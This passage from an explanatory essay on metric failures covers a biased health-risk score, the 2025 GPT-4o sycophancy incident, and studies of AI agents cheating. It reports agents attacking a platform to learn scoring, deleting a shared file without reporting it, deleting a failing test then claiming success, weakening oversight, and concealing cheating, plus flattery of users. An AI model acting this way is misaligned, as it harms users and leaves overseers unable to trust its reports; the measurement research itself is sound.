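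Doctors had the final say on most enrolments, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%.

The maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the maker and the researchers tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted costs, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build such improvements into a later version of the product.

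Unlike the flu index, which got worse as conditions changed, this score had the wrong target from the start. It could have passed a test against that target every year without anyone noticing the fault.

### User ratings and a flattering ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account.

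OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which reflect things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI chose to include this signal, but users' clicks determined which kinds of answer it rewarded, so it was only partly an automatically chosen metric. The signal was meant to reflect whether an answer had been good for the user. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them.

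The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and the other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Harmless changes can add up in this way, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback scores them 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering answer earns the higher total reward once feedback makes up more than 40% of the mix. If feedback starts at zero, a change that adds 25 percentage points to its share would be harmless alone, as would one that adds 20. Together they raise its share to 45%, and training then favours the flattering answer.

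OpenAI's offline tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But no test before the release specifically measured sycophancy. The company's A/B tests rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so they measure much the same kind of approval as the new reward signal. If people enjoy flattery at first, both the training score and the test result will rise.

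The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, though none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call". After watching the model in use for two days, the company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

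OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over a problem with the model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. Long-term satisfaction is a better goal but takes longer to observe, so the company would have to wait for it or predict it from early measurements, which again requires a valid surrogate.

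This is the only case discussed so far that plausibly involves Goodhart's law, because training increased the rewarded score. But the evidence is limited, because OpenAI published no figures for how sycophantic the model was before and after the update, and no experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs ratings from the other changes.

### AI agents that cheat on their tasks

An AI agent that can use a computer may also be able to interfere with the system that scores it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Their most common apparent motive was to learn how the test was scored, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

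A single incident can't show how common such behaviour is in other models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives comparable rates for 20 models. Gray Swan's researchers wrote 25 scenarios involving ordinary tasks and measured the share of runs in which an agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results and details of the test.

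| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent met the measurable target, free space, but harmed the people the store was for.

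The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance, but the order near the top is uncertain. The error range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, which almost reaches the rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Models from the same company also differ widely, so a model's developer is not a reliable guide to its behavior.

These are tests of released models, not records of their ordinary use, and the rates depend on the scenarios. Publishing the rates gives developers a reason to lower them. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder to train a model on them directly. The company sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

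Other tests give different rates because they count different things. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). According to a Chinese article on the same test (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*), the institute counted as cheating any attempt to break the rules or go beyond the task, such as searching the internet for an existing solution. GPT-5.4 made such attempts in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8%. The three OpenAI models had rates from 11.4% to 14.1%, and chance could explain their order.

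Cheating can also be hard to detect. The institute found that models did not always admit to cheating when asked, and that reading their written reasoning did not reveal every case. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human inspection and LLM judges can both be unreliable, so it builds known loopholes into coding tasks that software can detect an agent using. This makes counts of cheating more reliable, but only for the planted loopholes.

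### How often do failures occur in ordinary use?

Most records of agent misbehaviour cannot be used to calculate its rate, because they lack a count of all cases, including those in which nothing went wrong. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. These show that such behaviour occurs outside invented scenarios, but not how often, because they could have come from a thousand sessions or a billion.

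Larger collections have the same limitation. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 unverified reports from users, which a language model sorted into categories. It classed 217 (6.0%) as reward hacking and 1,566 (43.4%) as overeagerness, meaning that an agent did more than the user wanted. The 6.0% is a share of complaints, not of sessions. It probably also understates reward hacking's share of misbehaviour, because users easily notice an agent that does too much but may be satisfied with one that successfully fakes a result.

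A better approach is to check every session in a large set of ordinary ones. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, did this for the research organisation Transluce with 8,600 real programming sessions. About 5,000 came from a public collection and the rest from Transluce's own work. Zhang looked for agents that overstated their success or weakened the monitoring or review of their work without permission. In one session, an agent deleted a failing test, then said it had successfully converted the tests.

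Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own, and severe cases of weakened oversight appeared in 1.9% and 0.0%. These differences are so large that neither source represents programming agents in general. The users, tasks and models all differed, and the study can't show which of these mattered.

The study's own metric was also partly automatic. The model Claude Fable drafted detailed rubrics from short descriptions and examples, people revised them, and an LLM judge applied them to every session. When a behaviour is rare, even a few false alarms can greatly inflate its measured rate. If 1% of sessions contained severe overselling and the judge wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would report a rate of about 2%, and about half of its flags would be false. The researchers designed their procedure to avoid false alarms in severe cases. People could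 check a random sample of sessions to see how well this worked, but at such low rates the sample would have to be large.

Estimating how often automatically chosen metrics fail would be harder still. It would require a list of metrics in use, compiled without regard to how well they work, and a trusted measure of the outcome for each. Published cases can't supply such a list because successes are seldom investigated in detail. Some failures are also much easier to discover than others. Google Flu Trends' errors became obvious because the CDC published the true figures within two weeks. Organisations often adopt a metric because the outcome is slow or expensive to observe, and in those cases a failure may go unnoticed for years.
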